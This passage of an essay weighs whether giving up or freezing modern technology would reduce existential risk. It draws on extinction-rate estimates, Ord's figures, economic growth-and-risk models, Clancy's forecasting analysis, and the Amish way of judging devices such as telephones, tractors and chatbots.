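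| Yearly risk of natural extinction | How sure the limit is | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 14,000 | Almost certain | Below 0.7% | Below 7% |
| Below 1 in 87,000 | Likely | Below 0.12% | Below 1.2% |
| Below 1 in 870,000 (whole genus) | Likely, if earlier human species count | Below 0.012% | Below 0.12% |

All of these are upper limits, and the true risk could be far smaller.

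This method could be biased because only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can do the calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort the answer. Suppose extinction usually came within about a thousand years. A few lucky species might still develop science unusually early, but their scientists would find a record of about a thousand years, not 200,000. Our much longer record is therefore evidence against such a high extinction rate. The argument fails if a species always needs something like 200,000 years to develop science, but that seems implausible because the timing of cultural change has varied so much. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

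The limits hold only for dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk since prehistory, and some dangers would be greater after a rollback than they were then. The climate would still be warmer from burning coal, at least for a long while. Nuclear warheads would still exist unless someone had dismantled them first, which takes modern technology. If the rollback happened quickly, states short of food might fight over it while they still had those weapons. So the natural rate is a fair guide to the risk long after a careful rollback, but a poor one for the first few decades.

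### How much risk modern technology adds

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a best guess of about 1 in 6 for the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. He put the risk from artificial intelligence with aims opposed to ours at 1 in 10, from pandemics at about 1 in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, he gave no new numbers, but he thought that climate risk had fallen and that nuclear risk had risen, partly because of the war in Ukraine. He saw many changes in the risks from pandemics and AI but no clear direction.

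Ord's figures are personal judgements. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". But his total is so far above the natural risk that it would still be higher after correcting for a fairly large error. The natural risk over a century is almost certainly below 1 in 140. If Ord's total were ten times too high, the corrected figure of 1 in 60 would still be more than double that. Leaving out the danger from AI altogether would give a total of at least 1 in 30. If Ord's total were a hundred times too high, though, the corrected figure would be 1 in 600, and nobody could say with much confidence which risk was larger.

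Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer a rougher comparison that doesn't depend on Ord's table. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the lower of Kennedy's odds implies a risk of about 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the highest natural extinction rate consistent with the record. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an assumption, and Ord says there is no known scientific pathway from a war with present arsenals to extinction.

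A lasting rollback could therefore lower the risk of extinction, perhaps by a lot. People who reject rollback have to object to the harm it would cause or argue that it wouldn't last.

Whether giving up modern technology would do more harm than good depends partly on whether we count future people. For people alive now, a rollback looks far worse than the risk it would avert. A 1 in 6 chance of losing 8.3 billion people is an expected loss of at most about 1.4 billion, since some existential catastrophes would leave survivors. The loss of synthetic fertiliser alone could kill 4 billion if it happened suddenly. The comparison changes if we also count everyone who might live in later centuries, because extinction would prevent all of those lives and a rollback would allow some of them. Parents would expect to bury half their children, but that was true for most people who have ever lived, and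 few of us would say it would have been better if none of them had existed.

People who care most about the long-term future can't easily accept this trade either. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so on his view a permanent rollback would replace a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe with a certainty. The argument for rollback is most persuasive to someone who cares a lot about humanity's survival but fairly little about how well people live or what they achieve.

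### Asteroids, volcanoes and plagues

People without modern technology can do almost nothing about an approaching asteroid. They can't see most of them coming, let alone hit one with a spacecraft, as NASA did in 2022 to alter the orbit of a small one. The natural extinction rate already includes this risk, because it is estimated from the history of people who had no telescopes or vaccines, and mostly no stored grain. The rate is still low because *Homo sapiens* lived in many different environments, and a disaster had to kill nearly everyone in all of them to cause extinction.

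Modern defences matter more for disasters that leave survivors. We can't infer from humanity's long survival that these are rare, because a species can lose half its members many times without going extinct. In the estimates Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list, an asteroid at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, a 0.2 per cent chance in a thousand years. For volcanic eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, one estimate is once in 17,000 years, or nearly 6 per cent in a thousand years, but an older estimate is once in 1.1 million years.

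The largest eruption of the past two million years, Toba in Indonesia, happened about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it nearly wiped out humanity, but archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Those communities could switch to other wild foods. A billion farmers without modern technology would be more vulnerable, because they would depend on the next harvest and couldn't ship grain in bulk from places where crops had survived.

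Technology both reduces and increases the danger from plagues. Scientists produced several Covid vaccines within a year, though according to Ord the expert consensus had been that it would take at least a couple of years. Pre-modern doctors had nothing comparable, and European surgeons bled their patients for almost two thousand years. But diseases spread more slowly by sailing ship and on foot than by aircraft, and nobody in a pre-modern society could engineer a worse one. Ord thinks it very plausible that Covid escaped from a laboratory, and he describes credible investigations of its origin as about evenly split. Giving up modern technology would therefore remove the risk of diseases being engineered in laboratories or escaping from them, but it would also leave people without modern medicine to fight natural ones.

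### Why a rollback probably wouldn't last

All of this assumes that people would keep to the rollback for centuries, but they would have strong reasons not to. Unlike a ban on one weapon, a rollback would require everyone to give up plentiful food and medicine as well, and to trust that their neighbours were doing the same.

The Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser, shows what a group could gain by cheating on a rollback of technology. Erisman calculates that each hectare of farmland supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008, mainly because of synthetic nitrogen. Ammonia is also a raw material for explosives. When the Allies cut off Germany's supply of Chilean saltpetre in the First World War, German factories made munitions from ammonia instead, and Erisman thinks this may have prevented a swift Allied victory. He links explosives made from the process to between 100 and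 150 million deaths in the wars of the twentieth century. A group that rebuilt the process after a rollback could feed more people than its neighbours could, and could also make munitions. The neighbours would then have to rebuild it too or risk being attacked.

Hoping to be left alone has often failed to keep people safe. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, our ancestors, who had no industry, probably drove some other human species to extinction.

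Suppose the world after rollback had 100 regions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance per century of starting to rebuild. These numbers are invented. The chance that no region started rebuilding in the first century would be about 37 per cent, and over five centuries it would be under 1 per cent. Since one region's success would probably force others to follow, the rollback would depend on the least committed region.

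Knowledge would probably survive long enough to matter. Books can outlast the societies that wrote them, and people can copy them in secret. Even if people destroyed every chemistry textbook, survivors would still know that ammonia, antibiotics and atomic bombs can be made, which the first inventors had to find out.

Even with textbooks, rebuilding modern technology might take centuries. The skills needed to build high-pressure steel vessels, for example, could disappear within a couple of generations. Miners have already taken much of the coal and ore that was easiest to reach, though abandoned cities would contain plenty of scrap metal. People who remembered why their ancestors stopped might rebuild more carefully, but they might also do it in the middle of an arms race, with no treaties or inspectors left from the first time.

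If a rollback eventually fails, it only delays the danger. People would suffer the famine and the child deaths, and later generations would still invent the same weapons. A world authority could try to stop them, but it would probably need surveillance and weapons that it denied to everyone else. The rollback would then be incomplete, and the people in charge of it would hold the most dangerous technology.

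### People who would accept the loss

Anarcho-primitivists want to go back further than the steam engine. The American writer John Zerzan, probably the best known of them, traces hierarchy and domination to farming, and sometimes even to counting and symbolic language. Anarcho-primitivists believe that people in small foraging bands were freer and more equal, and had more time to themselves.

The mortality figures partly support the primitivists. Hunter-gatherers lost 48.8 per cent of their children and later farming societies lost about half, so thousands of years of agriculture seem not to have improved a child's chance of surviving to adulthood. The primitivists would have a strong case if the only alternative to foraging were life as a medieval peasant.

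But returning to foraging would mean giving up a world where 96 per cent of children survive. Foragers also need a great deal of land. By the usual estimates, only a few million people lived on Earth before farming, so a foraging world could support perhaps one in a thousand of the people now alive. Some primitivists reply that they aren't proposing to bring this about, and that industrial society will collapse whatever anyone does. If so, primitivism is advice for people who survive the collapse, and it offers no way to make humanity safer before then.

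The English writer Paul Kingsnorth asks for much less. His book *Against the Machine* (2025) describes modern life as the product of a single system of money, state power and technology that uproots people from place, community and faith. His practical advice in *Six Ways to Resist the Machine* (Plough, 2025) draws on an old Chinese distinction between "raw" barbarians, who lived beyond the reach of the state, and "cooked" ones, who lived under it without fully accepting it. A raw refuser today would smash the smartphone, sell the laptop and join a community of like-minded people, with the Amish as a guide. A cooked refuser stays in ordinary society and decides which technologies to refuse.

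The technologies Kingsnorth refuses include smartphones, QR codes, health passports and state-run digital currencies, and he has never willingly used an AI. According to Resurgence's *Rerouting to find meaning*, he moved his family to Ireland, where they live off the grid and work a subsistence farm. The reviewer in City Journal points out that he also has a laptop and an internet connection and takes his family on intercontinental holidays. Kingsnorth acknowledges such compromises, writing that "everything is compromised" and that most people can manage only the "cooked", or partial, form of refusal.

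He would have people give up mostly digital technology and its convenience, along with some jobs and social life. He doesn't want humanity to return to an earlier way of life ("What if we don't try to go back to anything?"), and he also wants to drop the idea of saving the world. A family that followed his advice could still buy food grown with fertiliser and take a sick child to hospital. This makes his proposal far more humane than the primitivists', but it would do much less to prevent extinction, since a household without a smartphone is as exposed to a nuclear war or an engineered virus as a household with one.

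His refusal of AI might make a difference if enough people joined him to stop companies from building it, because AI is the largest risk in Ord's estimate. That would restrict one technology, and nobody would have to give up fertiliser or vaccines.

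## Would stopping at today's technology make humanity safer?

A freeze would be far easier to live with than a rollback. People would keep fertiliser, vaccines and hospitals, and poor countries could go on adopting medicines that rich ones already use, so child deaths could keep falling for decades without new inventions. But governments would keep their nuclear weapons, and laboratories would keep every method that could already help someone start a pandemic, so those dangers would last as long as the freeze did.

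### State risk and transition risk

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the rates over a period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe over that period is *e*^(−*H*). In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a paper on slowing AI development, Gan (2026) uses the example of a 1 per cent monthly hazard, which adds up to 0.12 over a year, or about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe.

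Bostrom's 2014 distinction between state risks and transition risks matters a great deal for a freeze. A state risk grows with the time people spend in a dangerous condition. For example, each extra decade with nuclear arsenals is another decade in which a crisis could lead to nuclear war. People face a transition risk once, when they move to a new technology. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Waiting ten years would have made the test safer only if they had used the time to improve their calculations.

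As Gan points out, a pause removes transition risk while it lasts, but state risk continues. Slowing down doesn't remove transition risk, because people still take all the same steps, and they spend longer in each dangerous state along the way.

Drawing a ball from Bostrom's urn is a transition that can begin a dangerous state. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. If nuclear bombs had been easy to make, the vulnerability would have opened when someone discovered the method. It would have closed when someone found an affordable way to limit the damage, or when people lost the ability to make the bombs. If neither ever happens, he calls the world permanently vulnerable. A freeze would stop inventors from opening new vulnerabilities and from closing existing ones.

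### An example over 1,000 years

Suppose the hazard rate today is 0.1 per cent a year, a figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), take from the economist Nicholas Stern. A society that freezes its technology stays at that rate, while one that keeps inventing faces 0.5 per cent a year for fifty years. After that, its new technology either lowers the rate to 0.001 per cent, close to the likely upper limit on the natural extinction rate, or only returns it to 0.1 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

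Here is the chance of having avoided a catastrophe by each date:

| Years from now | Freeze | Progress, then 0.001% a year | Progress, then 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 78% | 78% |
| 100 | 90% | 78% | 74% |
| 250 | 78% | 78% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 77% | 30% |

In the favourable case, continued progress takes about 250 years to become safer overall than a freeze. People who care mainly about themselves and their grandchildren would therefore choose the freeze, even if they were sure the later technology would work. In the unfavourable case, progress never becomes the safer choice, because people go through fifty dangerous years and end up no safer than when they started.

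The later rate only has to fall below about 0.08 per cent a year for progress to be safer than a freeze over 1,000 years. The dangerous period could also be much worse than in the table. If the later rate were 0.001 per cent a year, people could face a risk of nearly 2 per cent a year for fifty years, a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over that period, and still be as likely to avoid catastrophe over the whole 1,000 years as they would be under a freeze.

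The comparison is just as sensitive to today's rate. At 0.01 per cent a year instead of 0.1, a frozen society would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and progress would need about 2,800 years to overtake it. We can't get the frozen rate from Ord's figure of 1 in 6 for a century, because much of that risk comes from AI and engineered pandemics that would probably require further inventions. If a freeze left only the risks he gives for nuclear war and climate change, each 1 in 1,000 per century, the rate would be about 0.002 per cent a year. A frozen world would then take about 9,000 years to build up as much risk as Ord expects this century.

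Stopping at today's technology would not remove the danger, since laboratories can already alter viruses and today's AI systems would still be running. But a commenter in the forum discussion *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* seems right that stagnation might be better if risk is low now but would reach a very high peak with further progress.

### Would richer societies buy more safety?

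People who expect later technology to be safer often have particular inventions in mind, such as faster vaccines. Economists add the more general reason that people pay more to stay alive as they get richer.

Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, begins with what he calls a Russian roulette model. Each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a proportion *g*, but there is a small probability *π* that it causes a disaster and kills that generation. A generation that does no research keeps its present consumption and runs no risk. To a close approximation, research is worthwhile as long as

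*g* > *π*/(1 − *π*) × *V*,

where *V* is the value people put on a period of life, divided by what they consume in it.

Suppose research raises consumption by 2 per cent a period and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing disaster. The research is worth the risk while *V* is below about 20. If *V* is 4 today, how soon it reaches 20 depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption, which economists measure with *γ*. If *γ* is 2, people stop doing research once they are about four times as rich. If *γ* is 1, they don't stop until they are millions of times as rich. If *γ* is below 1, *V* never rises in Jones's version, so people who find research worthwhile today always will.

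Jones assumes that each generation can stop developing technology without risk, so his model can't show whether a freeze would be safe.

Jones also has a fuller model, in which researchers can invent things that save lives, such as autopilots and pollution scrubbers. In this model, research continues but more of it goes into safety, and consumption might grow by 1 per cent a year instead of a possible 4 per cent. As evidence that something like this is happening, he reports that the health-related share of American research and development rose from around 7 per cent in 1960 to more than 25 per cent in 2006.

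This is only partly reassuring. People who buy a cancer drug get the benefit themselves, whereas protection against extinction also helps everyone who didn't pay for it, so each country has a reason to let others pay. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise mentions a lack of coordination as something that could stop richer societies from becoming safer. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true figure is much larger, because his estimate leaves out the cost of regulation and the many precautions that people take partly for other reasons.

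In 2020 Aschenbrenner modeled an economy that creates more existential risk as it grows, but in which richer people also spend more on reducing that risk. He suggested that we may be living in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. Risk would rise and later fall, in the upside-down U that economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth would make the next few decades more dangerous but bring the safer period closer, and even a short stagnation could deprive humanity of much of its future. He acknowledged that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew steeply with the size of the economy and research became much less productive.

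According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the most worrying risks probably come from new technology rather than consumption. Buying fewer cars, for example, would do little about engineered viruses. Without the link between risk and consumption, he argued, the model gives no strong reason to expect risk to fall.

### When faster growth lowers the total risk

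Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model makes risk depend directly on technology, which they believe answers Thorstad's criticism. They first assume that nobody does anything about safety and that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Advancing technology is then like driving along a dangerous road, where each stretch has its own risk per hour. A faster driver spends less time on every stretch, so driving faster lowers the total risk if the road eventually becomes safe enough. If it never does, the driver will eventually crash at any speed.

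One argument against a permanent freeze is that if the hazard rate stays at some level above zero for ever, the chance of surviving for ever is zero, just as a driver who parks on a dangerous stretch of road will eventually have an accident. The same argument applies to going backwards. A world reset to 1924 might be much safer from year to year, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough resets one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

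The two economists then add a government that can give up some consumption for safety. It uses a fraction *x* of what technology level *A* would allow people to consume, and the hazard rate is proportional to *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*, so the danger rises with better technology and falls with restraint. Long-term survival is possible in this model only if *β* is larger than *α* and *γ* is above 1. The first condition means that people can reduce the danger by keeping their old standard of living and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. The second means that they tire of extra consumption quickly enough to be willing to make that trade.

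In one simulation, which starts from Stern's hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the rate peaks about 25 years from now and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. On these figures, the case against stopping for ever is much stronger than the case for hurrying, and a delay of a few years would lower the chance of survival very little.

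The result that a freeze makes catastrophe certain also depends on the hazard rate never falling towards zero. But a society that stopped developing technology could still lower the rate by changing its politics or dismantling warheads. If the rate started at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every century, the cumulative hazard would never exceed 0.2, and the chance of surviving for good would be about 82 per cent, better than the favourable case of progress in the table. The rate could also rise, because bacteria would go on evolving resistance to existing antibiotics and more people might learn to use the dangerous methods that already exist.

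Progress can also fail to lower the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss several ways this could happen.

Stopping could make humanity safer if growth speeds up dangerous technology but not protection. In one example, the hazard rate is the level of technology, *A*, multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + *t*)², on a schedule that faster growth can't change. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative hazard levels off and people may survive. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the cumulative hazard rises without limit and catastrophe is certain. This worry motivates differential technological development, which tries to make protection arrive before the danger.

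Governments might also spend too little on safety. The economists' more optimistic results assume that policy is the best possible given how much people care about the future, and a severe and lasting enough policy failure would reverse those results. The economists also say that their argument gives no reason to oppose regulating dangerous technologies. In their model, growth lowers risk largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner.

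The answer changes most if the danger is pure transition risk, meaning that it comes only from taking new steps. If doubling the speed of progress exactly doubles the yearly risk, faster growth makes no difference to the total, because people run the same experiments sooner. If it more than doubles the yearly risk, perhaps because hurried researchers have no time to learn from each other's mistakes, faster growth increases the total, at least when nobody responds by taking more care. Even then, faster growth can sometimes be safer if a government does respond. But the economists admit that their formula makes this too easy, because in it one safety measure protects against every experiment under way at the time. Testing sewage for new diseases works like that, but protective equipment has to go into every laboratory. They agree that complete stagnation is the safest path when all the risk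 is transition risk.

A safe future may also be impossible. If *γ* is below 1, catastrophe is certain in the model whatever people do, but stopping early at a low level of technology could postpone it for a very long time. A society that believed this might reasonably prefer to stop.

In the abstract of their revised paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, they add that this rate stays positive as long as there is any state risk. 2PM infers that zero growth is never the safe option, which goes too far for anyone deciding about the next few centuries. In the 1,000-year example, the frozen society was safer for the first 250 years even in the case that favoured progress.

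### What is another year of science worth?

These models are too abstract for estimating how large the benefits and dangers of new technology are. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, tries to estimate both by comparing a world where science continues as usual with one where it stops for a year and then resumes. The pause makes people slightly poorer and less healthy later, but it delays the start of a more dangerous period, when small groups could use genetic engineering to make new viruses.

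In his simplest version, a parent could bring about such a delay for the sake of a child and a grandchild. The delay spares the child one year of the dangerous period, when the extra chance of dying is *d* a year. If the child died in that year, the grandchild would never be born, so the year puts two lives at risk and avoiding it is worth 2*d* of a lifetime. Clancy estimates that a year of science raises later incomes by 0.25 per cent and lengthens life by about 0.19 years. Losing these gains would make the grandchild's life about 0.39 per cent less good, with 0.13 per cent due to income and 0.26 per cent due to health. The parent should want the delay only if 2*d* is more than 0.39 per cent, so the break-even value of *d* is about 0.2 per cent a year.

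More detailed versions of the calculation give roughly 0.15 per cent. At today's population, that would be about 12 million extra deaths a year on average.

Clancy takes his estimates of the danger from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which recruited 170 people. About half were superforecasters, who have a good record of predicting short-term events, and the rest were mostly specialists in the risks being forecast. Participants made forecasts alone, debated in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists, then debated in mixed groups, revising their answers at each stage. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for predicting other participants' answers.

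Superforecasters and domain experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster said 4 per cent and the median domain expert 10.25 per cent. Clancy converts answers like these into an extra yearly risk of death between 0.002 and 0.04 per cent. Even the top of that range is well below his break-even level, so on this evidence the benefits of science outweigh its dangers, as long as none of those dangers ends civilisation.

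Including the risk of extinction can reverse that verdict. If a pandemic kills 1 per cent of people, the other 99 per cent can still enjoy better medicine and higher incomes, but extinction would end those benefits for everyone. The expected harm from a small chance of extinction therefore depends on the value of the whole future, whereas the benefit of one more year of science stays modest.

The forecasters also disagree far more about extinction than about mortality. Clancy estimates that the domain experts' yearly figure is about 20 times the superforecasters' for mortality and about 140 times for extinction. If the experts are right, one version of his model implies that accelerating science would be a mistake when the future is worth more than 100 years of present human welfare. Almost anyone who cares about people born after 2126 would value it at more than that. Multiplying the threshold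 by 140 to match the superforecasters' extinction figure raises it to roughly 14,000 years, though this ignores their other disagreements with the experts.

Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Only 14 of the domain experts specialised in biosecurity, which is a very small group to rely on. But the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved quickly, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. A careful person could put some weight on both groups. Even a 10 per cent chance that the experts are right would make the expected risk of extinction about 15 times the superforecasters' estimate.

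The forecasts are also weak evidence that the danger would pass. The domain experts' answers imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic is 0.18 per cent until 2030, 0.35 per cent from then until 2050, and only 0.05 per cent afterwards. Aschenbrenner's model predicts this pattern of rising and then falling risk. Clancy warns that most of these changes are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters, and people who gave a total for each date may not have considered the yearly rates their totals imply.

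His study can't settle the case for a permanent freeze, because a one-year pause only delays the dangerous period. A permanent freeze might prevent it, but people would also lose the benefits of all later science, including any protection against the dangers they already face.

### Would a permanent freeze be a catastrophe in itself?

Bostrom thinks giving up all further technology is unrealistic, because people almost everywhere would have to stop inventing things. He counts scientific ideas, ways of organising people and even ideologies as technology, so a complete halt would have to cover those too. If people managed it, the result would be permanent stagnation, which he considers an existential catastrophe.

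People who stopped at today's technology might live well for a very long time, but they would never learn how to stop ageing or settle other planets, if those things are possible.

Many people would find it strange to put a world that stopped at today's technology in the same category as extinction. If population and life expectancy stayed at today's levels, more than 100 trillion people would live in that world over a million years. Parents would still raise children, and musicians would still write new songs. Most of us don't think that dying at around 80 without having left the Earth makes our own lives catastrophes.

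A defender of Bostrom could answer that many of those 100 trillion people would die of diseases that further research could have cured. Those people would have a real complaint against whoever imposed the freeze, even if we ignore everyone who might have lived on other planets. That seems a strong reason to regret a freeze, but it isn't a reason to think a frozen world would be as bad as an empty one. Bostrom's definition doesn't imply this either, because two outcomes can both count as existential catastrophes even if one is much worse than the other.

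The dispute is about how good the frozen world would be compared with the best future people could reach. Score extinction at 0 and the best future at 100. Using Ord's figures again, suppose that carrying on has a 5 in 6 chance of leading to the best future and that a freeze has a 98 per cent chance of preserving the frozen world. Carrying on is then worth about 83 points on average, so the freeze is better only if the frozen world scores more than about 85.

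Two people could agree about every probability and still disagree about the freeze, because they value a frozen future differently. One who thinks a future is good enough once people are healthy, free and reasonably comfortable might give it 95 and choose the freeze. The other might count every additional happy life as a gain, expect people to settle other planets in enormous numbers, and give it less than 1. That person could justify a permanent freeze only if carrying on was almost certain to end in extinction.

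Bostrom's objection applies only to a freeze that never ends. If people stopped inventing for 200 years and then started again, they would lose very little of a future that could last millions of years. The main danger to that future would be the state risk during the pause, which adds up to an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent a year, but only 0.4 per cent at the lower rate based on Ord's figures. They would also need to use the 200 years to prepare, because they would face the same transition risks when they resumed.

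## What do the Amish restrict, and could everyone live by their method?

The Amish, whom Macron paired with the oil lamp, judge each device separately and accept many, whereas a rollback or a freeze treats technology as one thing to keep or give up whole. According to Elizabethtown College's *Technology* (2013), the Amish reject televisions, radios and personal computers outright, readily buy gas grills and shop tools, and modify other machines to make them acceptable. Donald Kraybill, a sociologist who has written several books about them, calls this "negotiating with modernity", as the Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way* reports.

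The Amish population is growing fast. The Elizabethtown College Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish adults and children lived in North America in June 2026, about a third more than in 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of those children join the church as young adults. Hardly any of the growth comes from outsiders joining.

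### How a church district decides

Each Amish church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, decides for itself whether to allow a new machine, because the Amish have no central authority. Its rules of conduct, the Ordnung, include rules on technology, and members nearly always pass them on by word of mouth. The historian Steven Nolt explains how the rules change in *You hold the whole world in your hand*. Twice a year, before communion, members review the Ordnung together, and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop can't decide for them, but he manages the agenda, so he can put off a vote on something new or ignore it while it spreads.

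The Amish make most of their decisions between those meetings. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired* who has visited Amish farms and workshops, describes a typical case in The Technium's *Amish Hackers*. A member who wants to try a new device asks his bishop, who agrees on the condition that the man will give it up if it doesn't help him or if it hurts others. His family and neighbours then watch how it affects him and them. If it seems to work, others copy him, but the bishops can still say no years later, as happened with credit cards. A few Amish got them, some overspent, their relatives had to help them out of debt, and the elders ruled against the cards.

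Kelly describes the bishops as more powerful than Nolt does, and Nolt is probably the better guide to the formal rules. They also seem to disagree about how cautious the method is. Nolt writes that the burden of proof is always on change. Kelly contrasts the Amish with followers of the precautionary principle, because the Amish let enthusiasts try things "until they prove harm". Both could be right, because someone who wants the Ordnung to allow a device has to persuade the district, but nobody has to prove the device safe before the trial begins.

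The Amish also learn about technology by using the rest of American society as an experiment, according to CSPO's *We're becoming a bit more Amish*. Kelly's impression is that they adopt a technology about fifty years after other people do, when it is cheap and its faults are well known.

The Amish watch for damage to their way of life. Wetmore (2007), in *Amish Technology*, found that a technology has to reinforce their tradition and religion as well as conform to them, and that the values they most want to promote include humility, equality and simplicity. They also set some limits because they like to keep technologies that make them look different from their neighbours, according to a summary of his article by Peaceful Societies, a website about peoples who live with little violence. A horse and buggy would do this even if cars were harmless.

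### Telephones, tractors and electricity

In the early 1900s, Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones. Nolt recounts that gossip on the lines led to a series of quarrels, and that the households all disconnected in 1910. The church had concluded that people on the telephone miss what they would learn from each other's faces, dress and silences. But telephones were still useful now and then, so families put up shared booths at the ends of their lanes, where the long walk discouraged chatting. Businesses later moved their telephones closer to the shop. Some still advertise 6:30 to 7:00 a.m. as the best time to call, because the owner stands by an outdoor phone then.

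A district may forbid telephones in the house without saying how far away the booth has to be, which leaves room for people to experiment. The Swartzentruber Amish of upstate New York are much stricter. They won't speak into a telephone at all, and ask their neighbours to make calls for them.

The Amish restrict tractors partly because they resemble cars. Most Amish refuse to own a car because cars make it easy to leave. When the first cars appeared, Kelly writes, the Amish noticed that drivers went off to shop or sightsee in other towns instead of visiting family or the sick. A farmer could use a tractor with rubber tyres in the same way, so some districts allow only steel wheels, which are no good on a road. Others let farmers keep a tractor at the barn but not take it into the field, or mount a diesel engine on a horse-drawn baler. A bishop gave Nolt another reason for refusing motors: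 "When the horse gets tired, you have to stop." He thought people should accept that limit because nobody was designed to work around the clock.

With electricity, the Amish object mainly to the public grid. A family with sockets in every room has in effect already accepted the next device. The Amish want to judge each device before finding a way to power it, such as batteries for clocks or propane for refrigerators. The grid would also tie them to the outside world, and they try to live in the world without being "of it".

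Amish workshops often run on compressed air. A diesel engine drives a compressor, which fills a tank, and pipes carry the air to saws, sanders and drills that the owners have converted from electric motors. Amish households also use air-powered blenders and sewing machines. Compressed air has an advantage over electricity because it can run most of the useful machines but not a television, the machine the church most fears. Peaceful Societies, drawing on Wetmore's article, quotes a minister who remarked that nobody among the Amish had yet found a way to power a television with compressed air. Inverters, which turn battery power into ordinary household electricity, lack this advantage because they could also power a television or a computer. Bishops have still generally allowed them in shops for things like cash registers, according to MIT Technology Review.

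### Smartphones, solar panels and chatbots

Amish builders began using mobile phones in the early 1990s, on sites that had no telephone lines. Kelly heard that the first to ask about using them were two ministers who worked as contractors, and that their bishops suggested leaving the phones in the hired drivers' vans. Many people saw this as just a telephone booth on wheels. Phones with internet access, which spread after 2007, were harder to accept because they brought into the house what the churches had kept out by refusing television. In 2014 an Amish businessman told young people in Lancaster County that people choose badly when they choose alone, and that these phones hide their choices from anyone who might help.

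Some districts responded by adopting phones with fewer functions. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, the media scholar Lindsay Ems describes a settlement that sent out about 100 building crews a day and developed a "black-box phone" for them. It is a landline telephone that plugs into a vehicle's cigarette lighter and has an attachment connecting it to the mobile network. The crew shares it, everyone nearby can hear the conversation, and it can't send texts or reach the internet. Nolt found districts in three states where members had replaced their mobile phones with a similar box that has a cordless handset.

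This is a small counterexample to the inseparability claim. Phone companies sold calls and the internet as one product, and a few thousand people with no political power still got calls without the internet. But this was an easy case, since a telephone works without a web browser. Biologists can't as easily separate the safe uses of a method for building viruses from the dangerous ones, because someone who can build a harmless virus for a vaccine already has much of the skill needed to build a deadly one.

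Solar panels have been less controversial because they supply electricity without a connection to the grid. Their uses include charging batteries, running electric fences and powering household appliances, according to Elizabethtown College.

Some Amish have more recently begun using AI chatbots. In Holmes County, Ohio, the journalist Erik German visited Daniel Wengerd, a minister whose congregation forbids smartphones and social media but allows e-bikes, flip phones, solar electricity and filtered internet access. Wengerd's wife had caught him using a chatbot to write her a Valentine, according to QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), which carries German's report for *New York Magazine*. Most other uses are more routine, such as emails, contracts and spreadsheets. A local historian guesses that fewer than half of the county's Amish are online and that under 10 per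 cent of those have tried AI. That would be a couple of thousand people at most, in a settlement of about 40,000, according to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*.

One of them, Lewis Wengerd, needed to research an excavating machine when he had no computer at hand, so he called ChatGPT's telephone number from his flip phone. The ban on smartphones didn't stop him from using the chatbot, but it does seem to keep people from using one all evening. Harrison Dupré reports in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that Lewis's brother John told German he can't lie in bed for half an hour asking a chatbot questions. When John goes home, he rides a horse or feeds the chickens.

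### Is this pre-modern living?

Most Amish use at least some of everything that a pre-modern life would exclude. They burn diesel and propane, spread chemical fertiliser and pesticides, go to modern doctors, and support research into their own genetic diseases. Michigan Public's *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful* (2013) shows a Lancaster County family with electric lights on all three of its buggies and battery-powered windscreen wipers on one.

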